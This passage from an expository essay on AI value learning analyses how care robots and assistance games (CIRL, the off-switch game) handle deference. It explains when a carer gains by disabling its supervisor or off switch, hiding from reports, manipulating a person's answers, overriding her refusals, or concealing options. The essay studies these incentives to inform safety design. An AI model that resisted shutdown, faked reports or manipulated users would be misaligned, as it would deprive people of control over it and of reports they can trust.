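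All of these estimates project the carer's own wants onto the other agent to some degree. Suppose the carer values water at 1 and sherry at 0, whereas Anna values sherry at 1 and water at 0.2. If the carer gives Anna's reward a weight of 10 but estimates it from its own values, it would give up as many as 10 points on its own task to bring her a glass of water. By Anna's values, the same weight makes the glass worth only 2. Raising the weight makes the carer more insistent but doesn't correct the mistake. The carer also has no reason to ask Anna what she wants, because its estimate treats her wants as certain.

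Mohamed and colleagues tested a milder mismatch, in which two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1. The self-referenced agents couldn't detect this difference, but they still divided the returns more evenly than agents that saw the true rewards, and left the poorest better off. However, the agents that could see the difference didn't act on it, so the test can't show how much is lost through projection. Every agent was also rewarded for apples. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle agents whose rewards come from different events, which is Anna's situation.

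Agents with identical tastes can misjudge each other too. In some versions, agents estimated the others' prospects as well as their past rewards, using values learned from their own position. This helped the inequity-averse agents when everyone saw the whole map. When each agent saw only a small area around itself, the estimates of past rewards stayed accurate (a correlation of at least 0.98), but the estimates of prospects became inaccurate. Inequity-averse agents without memory then harvested nothing in Clean Up, because they reacted to inequalities that didn't exist.

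### Penalties, gates and vetoes

Balogh's construction deals with outbidding directly. It returns to the water world, where a "mother" network supervises the learning carer, its "child", for a while and then leaves. Balogh first examines simpler mechanisms.

One option is a fixed penalty of c points for every harm. Serving Anna earns the carer thanks worth 3, so neglecting her gives a higher total reward once the video game's reward exceeds 3 + c. A penalty of 10 raises that threshold to 13, and a penalty of 1,000 raises it to 1,003. A fixed penalty is enough only if the designer knows in advance a limit on how much the carer could value any action. If all values lie between −M and M, the worst case is a choice between an acceptable action worth −M and a harmful one worth M − c after the penalty, so the penalty works exactly when c is greater than 2M. If M is 100, for example, the penalty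 must be above 200.

Another mechanism, a *multiplicative gate*, multiplies the value of a harmful action by a fraction g. In one of Balogh's settings, serving Anna and carrying on is worth about 34 points, while neglecting her is worth about 32 plus any one-off prize for doing so. With g = 0.5, the carer neglects her when half the sum of 32 and the prize is more than 34, so the prize has to exceed about 36. With g = 0.01 it has to exceed 3,391, and with g at one millionth, about 34 million. For any g above zero, a large enough prize leads to neglect. A steady rise in the game's reward is less of a threat, because a carer that fetches the water also gets the higher reward when it goes back to playing. Such a rise can cause neglect only if g is above roughly 0.94.

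The veto gives every forbidden action a value of minus infinity. Balogh proves that no other value works if acceptable actions keep their ordinary values and those values can vary without limit. Rescaling the values of acceptable actions to between 1 and 2, and those of forbidden actions to between 0 and 1, leads to the same choices without using infinity. In both cases, the carer's preferences apply only after the veto has determined which actions are acceptable.

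A veto also has to account for later harm. When the water is poisoned and two steps remain, playing the game for one step harms nobody yet, but it leaves too little time to swap the water and then serve Anna. A veto that checked only immediate harm allowed this, and avoidable harm followed in 18 of 162 test episodes. The forward-looking veto prevented all avoidable harm, but the carer's average return fell to 23, from 69 with no veto.

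In a further test, carers moved to a larger world with new people after the supervisor had left, and Balogh raised the game's reward from 2 to 60. In all five runs, harm stayed at the level no carer could have avoided. The carer's concern for Anna no longer depends on how attractive its other work is, which a weighted sum can't offer.

The guarantee holds only in a finite world that the carer models correctly. When Balogh let two people be thirsty at once, the old grades allowed unsafe actions because they reflected only one of the requests. Carers that learned only from immediate harm did not pass an earlier pre-registered test. One of its five runs ended with substantial avoidable harm, and two of the pass criteria turned out to be badly chosen.

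The veto doesn't protect the supervisor either. If the carer can switch her off, it gains by doing so whenever the thanks are worth less than about 0.82 times the game's reward per step. For example, if the thanks are worth 3 and the game is worth 4, the carer gains by switching her off.

A veto could also make the carer more controlling. Suppose a designer adds falls to the list of serious harms. Balogh grades each action by the worst outcome that could follow, and letting Anna walk to the kitchen could end in a fall. The veto would therefore forbid letting her walk whenever the carer had a safer option, such as keeping her in her chair. Under a weighted sum, her pleasure in walking could outweigh a small risk. Balogh's experiments don't test this, because Anna never tries to fetch her own water.

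### Relieving the signal instead of the cause

A carer that can't observe someone's condition directly has to rely on signs of it, and may be able to change those signs. In the last of Yoshida and Man's experiments, the Possessor could no longer observe the Partner's energy. Instead, it saw an expression that a fixed network computed from that energy, and it learned to infer energy from expressions by comparing its own expressions with its own energy. This assumes that both agents express hunger the same way.

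The decoding worked. In the corridor, pairs survived about 2,800 steps when the Possessor both saw the decoded hunger and was coupled to it, compared with about 340 when the Possessor only saw the hunger.

In this set-up, the Possessor can change the Partner's expression only by feeding it. Suppose the Possessor could also make a hungry Partner look content while continuing to eat. With the drives from the food-sharing example, the Possessor would gain 1.47 − 0.29 = 1.18 on average by feeding the Partner, and the full 1.47 by disguising its hunger. The coupled Possessor would choose the disguise and let the Partner starve, because its reward depends on how the Partner looks, not on whether the Partner has eaten.

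In a similar experiment, Balogh gave the carer an extra action, hiding, which earned the same reward as the fast version of its own task and made the report on Anna read "fine". A carer that had learned its grades from reports came to treat hiding as fully acceptable. It hid on almost every step, with someone waiting about half the time. Actual harm was 22 times the unavoidable level, though reported harm was zero.

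Another carer graded changes in people's actual state and counted any request that disappeared without relief as a failure to help. Its harm stayed at the unavoidable level, although nobody had given it a rule against hiding.

Even partial reliance on reports can undo the protection. If a fraction f of the teaching signal comes from a source that always reports "fine" (a grade of 1), the learned grade for neglect rises from 0.2 towards 0.2 × (1 − f) + f. That limit reaches the veto's threshold of 0.5 when f is 0.375. In simulations with f at 0.4, the guarantee failed after 27 updates.

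Grading the carer on Anna's actual state protects her only if the carer can't fake her relief, for instance by making it look as if she has drunk. Balogh suggests that if the carer can fake it, Anna's thanks would have to serve as the evidence. But such a carer may also be able to persuade her to thank it.

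## How does an assistance game make a machine defer to a person?

The carers in the last section had work of their own, and many of them guessed what Anna wanted from what they wanted themselves. An *assistance game* changes both. The carer has no separate reward, so it can't earn more from a video game than from helping Anna, and nobody has to choose how much weight to give her reward. The carer's reward is the same as Anna's, measured by her own goals, which it doesn't know at the start.

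*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the assistance game its standard form, called CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning is an older method in which a machine observes someone's behaviour and infers which reward function would explain it. The machine shouldn't simply adopt that function as its own. If a robot learns from watching people in the morning that they want coffee, it should help them get coffee rather than try to get some for itself.

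### The parts of the game

| Part | Symbol | In Anna's house |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | Where Anna is, what is on the table |
| The person's actions | Aᴴ | Point, speak, walk, wait |
| The carer's actions | Aᴿ | Bring sherry, bring tea, ask, wait |
| Transition probabilities | T | The chance that a trip to the kitchen succeeds |
| Possible goals | Θ | Wanting sherry, wanting tea |
| Shared reward | R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | 1 for the drink she wants, 0 for the other |
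| Prior | P₀(s, θ) | 60% sherry, 40% tea |
| Discount | γ | 0.95 per step |

The game starts with a random draw of a state and a goal θ from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only Anna sees θ, which stays the same for the whole game. At each step, both players see the state, each chooses an action, and both receive the same reward. The carer's policy can depend only on the states and actions so far, so the carer has to learn about θ from what Anna does. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward.

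Games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to consider everything the other may have seen. Here Anna's only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker. This decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step the coordinator tells the carer what to do and gives Anna a rule, such as "point at the cupboard if you want sherry, otherwise wait". The hidden state is the state of the world together with θ, so 50 world states and two possible drinks make 100 hidden states. The reduction also means that the carer doesn't need to remember the whole history, because some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the carer's current probabilities for θ.

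Real households have no coordinator, so the two players have to find matching policies as they go. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a one-step game that the players repeat many times. With ten possible goals and five actions per player, there are already about 30 billion pairs of policies. The paper's learning rules run efficiently and guarantee, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair would have produced. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. This limit applies to the worst case, and players may do much better in easier games.

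### Why the person should teach

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, acting that way is often a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ ranges from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

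Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. The robot then concludes that she prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In total, making two staples leads to 92 × (1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better once θ is above about 0.45. By symmetry, this holds until θ reaches about 0.55.

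Nobody told her to teach or the robot to learn. Both do so because they share a reward.

The researchers found the same pattern in a navigation task, where a simulated person steered a robot around a grid before the robot continued alone. A demonstrator who ignored the robot's learning went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there. One who wanted the robot to learn also visited other good areas, which earned less reward but showed the robot more about where the rewards were. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots did better on every measure after the second kind of demonstration.

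### The off switch

Teaching makes the carer more useful, but deference also requires it to accept a refusal. A machine with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Balogh's carer had a similar reason to switch off its supervisor. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether uncertainty about the person's goals could remove the machine's reason to resist.

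Suppose the carer is thinking of moving Anna's bed downstairs, and the move is worth U to Anna. The carer can go ahead without asking, which is worth E[U], the average of U given its beliefs. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her the plan and wait, leaving her free to switch it off. If she is rational and knows U, she allows the move when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

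The carer believes that there is a 70% chance that she would welcome the move (U = +10) and a 30% chance that she would hate it (U = −20). The three options are then worth:

- going ahead: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for her decision: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The carer waits. It gains 6 over its next best option, which is the average harm that her veto prevents (0.3 × 20).

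The result doesn't depend on these numbers. For any U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average can't be lower than the value of either alternative. It is strictly higher whenever the carer thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is the main theorem of *The Off-Switch Game*. The carer leaves the switch alone because Anna's decision depends on information it lacks, even though the reward contains no term for obedience.

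The carer therefore gains from waiting only if it is really uncertain whether she would welcome the move. If p is the probability that she would, the gain is the smaller of 10p and 20(1 − p). At p = 0.7 that is 6, at 0.99 it is 0.2, and at 1 it is zero. If consulting her reduces the gain by 0.5 because she dislikes fuss, the carer stops consulting her once it is more than 97.5% sure. It defers less as it learns what she wants, much as the welfare maximizer did. Designers can't solve this by making the machine doubt everything, because a machine with too much doubt can't tell which plans are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

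The argument also depends on Anna knowing what she wants and acting on it. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the carer would do better to disable it and go ahead. A person who often makes mistakes falls somewhere between the two cases. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that the carer may not defer even to a perfectly rational person if it can see things that she can't. The argument also assumes that Anna's decision is the carer's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

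### Why a hidden goal discourages deception

In the earlier example of sherry and tea, a carer that scored itself by Anna's current wants gained by persuading her to like tea. In an assistance game, θ is fixed, so changing what she says about tea doesn't change the carer's score. If θ is "sherry", the nine cups of tea are still worth 1.8, while trying for sherry is worth 5.

Manipulation also destroys evidence that the carer needs. Suppose both drinks are in the house and the carer starts with the prior in the table, 60% for sherry. If it asks and she answers honestly, it brings the right drink every time and earns 1. If it first coaches her to say "tea" whatever she wants, her answer gives it no information about her preference. The best it can then do is bring sherry, which earns 0.6 on average, 0.4 less than if it hadn't coached her.

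*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows when this protection holds. In its example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker will bring a reward of 10 and being a doctor 1, each by the standards of that career. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process *riggable*, because the learner can steer what it learns. If the parents always agree, asking either one leads to the same result, so the child can only find out what they think. This process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the goal depends on facts that the learner can discover but not alter.

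A learner that can't shift its goal on average can still manipulate it. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays White if a coin lands heads and Black if it lands tails, and is normally rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards. White's victory is still the goal half the time, so the average goal hasn't changed, but the program now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

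An assistance game is uninfluenceable by construction, because chance picks θ before the carer acts. The AI researcher Rohin Shah makes this point in a comment quoted in the blog post *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. An optimal carer treats whatever happens as evidence about a true reward, so it can't expect to push its own beliefs in a convenient direction. The post replies that the hard part is still to say what a person's preferences are.

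I think the reply is fair, because the protection comes from an assumption about Anna.

 

The game requires that the carer cannot change the person's goals. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let her preferences change from round to round, but they fix the whole sequence before play begins. They prove that learning faces fundamental limits if preferences can respond to earlier rounds, as real preferences do. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) objects that human values do not exist before care as fixed things a machine can extract. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one at all.

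If Anna's wants can change, the designer has to decide which of them θ stands for, which is the same choice as in the table of eight objectives. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with a fixed goal, an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the person observes.

### Correcting a carer without words

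The off switch lets Anna give a clear yes or no. More often she will correct the carer by what she does, which works only if the carer understands the correction. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) call a person *pedagogic* if she chooses her actions partly to inform the machine. A machine is *pragmatic* if it expects this and interprets her actions accordingly. A *literal* machine assumes that she acts as though it already knew her goal.

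In a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup but the robot expects her to want salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toast. Salad also needs spinach, while soup needs the robot to purée the tomatoes. On her second turn, the person waits. The literal robot doesn't infer from this that she wants soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make this clear, so it makes soup.

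With four recipes and a simulated person who chose fairly reliably, the pragmatic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the literal approach. With a very erratic person, the figures were 29% and 24%. The person and the machine also have to agree on what each signal means. Pressing a blue button could mean "bring the red object" if both expected it to, although people would probably find it more natural for a blue button to mean the blue object.

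A robot usually can't work out such codes fast enough while someone waits. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which one round of reasoning is enough. They also show why a literal robot can be impossible to correct.

In one example, one block stands on top of another, and the person and the robot will each add one more. There are two possible shapes. The first needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, added in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot assigns that a 20% probability.

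She puts her block at the side. The literal robot calculates that someone who wanted the first shape would always do this, and someone who wanted the second would do it half the time. Its probability for the first shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3. That is still below a half, so it puts its block on top and completes the second shape. If she had started on top, its probability for the second shape would have risen to 1, and it would have completed that shape by adding a block at the side. Neither move gets her the shape she wants. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the first shape is below one third, however rational it assumes her to be.

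The pragmatic robot imagines a person who knows how the literal robot would respond and chooses her move accordingly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the literal robot make some mistakes, fewer when one option looks much better to it than the other. With one setting of the error rate, a person who wanted the second shape would expect 1.76 points from starting on top and 1.32 from starting at the side. A person who wanted the first shape would expect −0.24 from the top and 0.68 from the side. Each goal now has a different best opening move. If the person chooses rationally, the pragmatic robot can infer from a block at the side that she wants the first shape, however unlikely that seemed before.

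Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round gives the best pair of policies for the whole game if every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of goals and actions. They call the resulting robot *corrigible*, meaning that the person can correct it whatever it believed at first. The result doesn't cover games in which one action is the best signal for several goals. It also depends on the person choosing her move as a signal. If she wants the second shape but starts at the side out of habit, she will get the first.

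### Building houses with an assistant

Most experiments with assistance games have used tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person sees the blueprint of a house, and an assistant helps build it without seeing the blueprint. Both players gain 1 point each time a block is correctly placed or removed, and lose 1 point each time this is done incorrectly.

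PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. Most of the assistant's guesses were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then rewarded it only for its own blocks. This helped a little, but they warn that it is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building and placing the blocks itself. Sharing the reward removes this incentive to control the person, because the assistant then gets the same reward for a correct block whoever places it.

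The AssistanceZero method separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It also suggests promising actions and estimates how well the rest of the game will go. The search uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the number of times the person placed or removed a block from 200 to 158.

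Training an assistant this way requires a model to stand in for the person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two that only pursued the reward built much too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, when real people had finished 25%. Three that imitated recordings of five people predicted individual actions better, but small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. The other three combined imitation with planning. The researchers chose one of these, which built at close to human speed and produced an assistant that also worked well with the other models.

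Sixteen people then built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how it responded to correction: when someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones.

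This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a helpful machine on a task with a huge number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, because the blueprint was fixed and the assistant could not persuade anyone to want a different house.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The model that learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through would gain nothing by doing so if the judge could check the booking. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports a related experiment that trained small assistants in long conversations with simulated users. Every trained version met more of the requirements on a set of test tasks than the original model.

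### Taking on the weaker party's goals

In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025), Brian Christian sees an element of care in a machine that infers a person's goals and adopts them. Children start to do this at about eighteen months, when they will open a door for an adult whose hands are full. When a machine does it, the stronger party serves the weaker one's goals, as a carer does and a master does not. Christian is writing about inverse reinforcement learning, but the comparison with care fits an assistance game even better, because the machine in an assistance game can also ask, wait and accept correction.

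The carer will also respect Anna's independence if that is one of her goals, and will let her walk to the kitchen once it has learned this. Since θ is fixed, the carer gains nothing by persuading her that she would rather be looked after. But if she doesn't value her independence, the carer won't either, and it will fetch every drink for her if it is more reliable than she is.

The machine also differs from a human carer in having nothing of its own to give up. Christian points out that caring for someone, especially a child, often means refusing what they ask for or physically stopping them. In an assistance game, the machine can justify a refusal only by concluding that the request doesn't reflect the person's real goal. That works for Anna and the poisoned glass, because she wants a drink and doesn't know about the poison, but it works less well for a toddler who wants a biscuit and knows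 what is in the tin.

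## When does an assistance game still reward manipulation or overriding?

The reasoning that gives a carer too little power to refuse a toddler a biscuit may still let it override Anna too easily. If the carer can conclude that she doesn't really want what she asks for, it can also ignore her "no". This problem doesn't arise in the off-switch argument because that argument rests on three assumptions: Anna never decides wrongly, the carer understands her correctly, and the carer knows nothing relevant that she doesn't.

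### When the person makes mistakes

The carer was 70% sure that Anna would welcome having her bed moved downstairs (+10) and gave a 30% chance that she would hate it (−20). Suppose now that she answers wrongly at a rate e, so that she sometimes refuses a move she would like or allows one she would hate. Waiting for her decision is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e.

Going ahead without asking is still worth 1, so the carer waits as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. Anna therefore keeps her veto even if her answers are only slightly more accurate than chance.

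After some years the carer knows her better and is 99% sure that she would welcome the move. Going ahead is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. Waiting is better only if her error rate e is below about 0.02, so if she decides correctly 97 times in 100, the carer does better by going ahead without giving her the chance to refuse. By the carer's estimate, about three in four of her refusals would be mistakes.

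Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version of this trade-off. They assume that the carer's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The gain from waiting is then

σ² × (how strongly her decision responds to the plan's value) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the carer's best guess).

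The second term is what the carer would lose if the person's decisions were random. As the carer becomes more certain, σ² shrinks and so does the first term. If the carer is completely certain, waiting is optimal only if the person never errs.

Overriding a person is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But the same calculation could justify denying Anna an off switch, and it relies on the carer's own estimate of how often she errs. A carer that is already sure it knows what she wants will count each refusal as another error, which raises the estimate and gives it more reason to ignore the next refusal.

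### When the carer misunderstands her

To learn from what Anna does, the carer needs a *human model*, an assumption about how her behaviour depends on her goals, beliefs and mistakes. If the carer can predict how manipulation will distort her answers, it can correct for the distortion and lose no information. The last section's argument that manipulating Anna destroys evidence about what she wants does not apply to such a carer.

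Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, construct an assistance game that rewards manipulation. A person wants option 0, 1 or 2, with equal probability. She reports her preference accurately if the machine leaves her alone, but if it manipulates her, she reports the next number up, or 0 if she wants 2. The machine can therefore manipulate her, reverse the shift in her answer and still choose correctly. With the payoffs in the example, this is its best policy and scores more than the 2/3 it would get by leaving her alone and doing what she asks.

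If manipulation actually affects her differently, subtracting one gives the wrong option and the same policy scores −2/3, whereas switching the machine off would have scored 0. Leaving her alone and obeying her scores 2/3 under either human model, but an assistance game rewards the policy with the highest expected score under the machine's prior.

Suppose Anna chooses between water, tea and sherry, and the right drink is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. A leading question saves time worth 0.2 but makes her name the drink after the one she wants on the list. If the carer is right about this effect with probability p, the leading question is worth 1.2p − 0.8(1 − p), compared with 1 for asking plainly. The carer therefore manipulates her when p is above 0.9. She may still get the right drink every time, but only because the carer serves a different drink from the one she names.

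The carer may also have the wrong formula for the person's reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign, so that the machine values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. That is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the faulty machine chooses the risky action whatever it learns about θ from the person's orders.

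In the 5% of cases where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50, which lowers their average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% of cases add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the person would be better off without the machine. An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty machine ignores that order too.

Hard-wiring the machine to shut down on command restores a positive value of 0.9, until the machine finds a way to avoid situations in which the person can give the command. Carey also considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. A large reward makes even a working machine switch itself off. A reward equal to what the machine expects to lose by shutting down works if the machine loses something by avoiding the switch, but fails if it gains even slightly. Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module that they can verify separately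 and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

### When the carer has nothing left to learn

Once the carer has learned all it can about what Anna wants, it has no reason left to defer to her. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection, known as *fully updated deference*, against Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games began. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that is trying to serve human preferences. The AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

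The carer may stop deferring well before it has learned everything. Suppose it is again 70% sure about the bed, and Anna's answers are wrong 10% of the time. Waiting for her is worth 7 − 13 × 0.1 = 5.7. Suppose the carer could instead disable its switch and read her diary, which would mislead it only 5% of the time. That would be worth 7 − 13 × 0.05 = 6.35. The carer therefore disables its switch and reads the diary instead of asking her, because the game rewards using the most accurate source, even if that source isn't Anna.

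This may be harmless if the diary leads the carer to the right answer, but that defence works only for errors that evidence can correct. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that value learning is designed to converge on human values, so a system that starts close enough should move closer. However, watching people forever would not correct the sign error in Carey's faulty machine, because no value of θ would make it choose the safe action.

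### When the carer hides things

Even a carer with the right goals and a correct model of Anna may have reason to limit what she sees. Emmons and colleagues say an action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effects and reward but left the person better informed. They find three reasons for an ideal assistant to interfere.

An assistance game can still reward an assistant for hiding options when it can't communicate what it knows. In one example, a person asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which will work on her computer. If it can't tell her, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. She can then choose freely from the rest, but she doesn't know that any were removed. If the assistant can communicate freely and she understands it, it no longer needs to hide anything.

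The assistant may also have an incentive to mislead a person in order to learn her preferences. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that are both built around ordinary processors. She cares much more about whether a computer specialises in graphics processors, and the assistant will later have to make that choice for her. It therefore makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and observes which she picks. This is close to a lie, and the assistant gains from it even if it can send her messages, because it needs information from her. The incentive disappears if she can tell it her preferences, or if she chooses in order to inform it.

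The remaining reason is that full information can lead to worse decisions. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary identifies the better setting, and a full manual also gives its value. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options seem closer in value. With the summary, the person compares an average of 4 with 0 and chooses correctly about 98% of the time, for an expected value of 3.93. With the manual, she chooses correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost always when it is 7, for an expected value of 3.86. The assistant therefore gives her the summary.

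In one simulation, a person chose between five products, each with one quality that only she could see. The assistant could see a second quality for two of the products, and could hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, its best policy was to hide four of the five, which amounted to choosing for her. As her choices improved, hiding products wasted more of what she knew. When the assistant had no private information, hiding anything lowered the score.

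Not all of this is manipulation. Anna might well approve of a short summary, and someone who knows the assistant's policy can still assign accurate probabilities to what it has hidden. The false choice between computers is harder to defend. An assistance game has no separate term for honesty, so it rewards the summary and the false choice in the same way.

### When each knows something the other doesn't

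Private information also weakens the off switch. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
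|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person does best to allow the code only on the new system, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better by running old code immediately and asking only about new code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Both choose perfectly given what they know, and the assistant still bypasses her half the time. Because it asks only about new code, she can infer from a request that the code is for the new system.

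Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer to her less. In a variant with three equally likely system versions, she at first can't tell two of them apart, and the assistant always waits for her decision, with an average payoff of 1. If she learns the exact version, the assistant does better by running one type of code without asking, which yields 4/3, than by always waiting, which yields 7/6. Giving the assistant less information can also reduce deference, and so can letting it send one more message. But if it can send her everything it has seen, at least one optimal policy always leaves the decision to her.

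These policies earn the highest shared reward, but they can still be objectionable because, according to the paper, a reward function may leave out some of what the person cares about. She may mind that the assistant ran code on her computer without asking, even if the average result was better.

### When her wants change

An assistance game normally treats the person's goal θ as fixed. Suppose a carer starts out 60% confident that Anna prefers sherry to tea, and assumes that she names the wrong drink 5% of the time. Each request for sherry multiplies the odds of sherry by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and each request for tea divides them by 19. If Anna asks for sherry on twenty evenings and then comes to prefer tea, the carer treats her next twenty requests for tea as mistakes and brings sherry each time. Those twenty requests only return it to 60% for sherry, so it doesn't bring tea until she asks a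 twenty-first time.

Allowing for changing preferences fixes this and also gives the carer a lasting reason to ask. Suppose Anna's feelings about going to the day centre have a 1% chance of reversing each day. A welcome trip scores 10, an unwelcome one −20, and asking her −0.5. After she says yes, the carer's confidence that she still wants to go falls to 98.0% after two days and 97.1% after three. It asks again on the third day, because asking is worthwhile whenever its confidence is below 97.5%. The carer never becomes fully updated, because her preferences keep changing. This is the strongest argument for permanent uncertainty, because the doubt comes from a fact about Anna and the designer doesn't have to pretend that the carer knows less than it does.

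But if Anna's wants can change, the carer may be able to change them, and the designer again has to choose which of her wants to score the carer by.

Carey and Everitt offer a test of control that doesn't require choosing between a person's old and new wants. They call a machine's policy *non-obstructive* if the person would do at least as well with it as with the machine switched off, even if her values and behaviour changed. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what she wants anyway, and then serves her present values by doing the opposite of what she tells it. Its policy fails this test because, if she came to want simply to be obeyed, the policy would score −1, whereas switching the chatbot off would score 0.

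They prove that a policy passes this test, for all changes that leave her as watchful as before, if and only if it shuts down whenever she asks and keeps her *vigilant*. She is vigilant if she asks it to shut down whenever she would expect to be better off without it. An assistance game doesn't guarantee either property.

### When several people share a carer

So far the carer has served only Anna, who has no reason to mislead it about her goals. If it also serves her neighbour Bert, each of them may gain by exaggerating. Suppose they eat together and the carer cooks the meal with the highest total of reported values:

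| | Soup | Fish | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bert | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

If Anna and Bert report honestly, the carer cooks fish. If Anna claims to value soup at 1 and everything else at 0, soup wins with a total of 1. She gains 0.1 and Bert loses 0.45. If Bert then claims to want only curry, soup and curry tie, and fish, the best meal for the two of them together, scores 0.

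*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) uses a classic result from voting theory to show that this problem is hard to avoid. If what people do while teaching the machine matters little compared with what it does afterwards, only two kinds of deterministic method give each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do. One kind allows just two possible outcomes, and the other lets one person decide alone.

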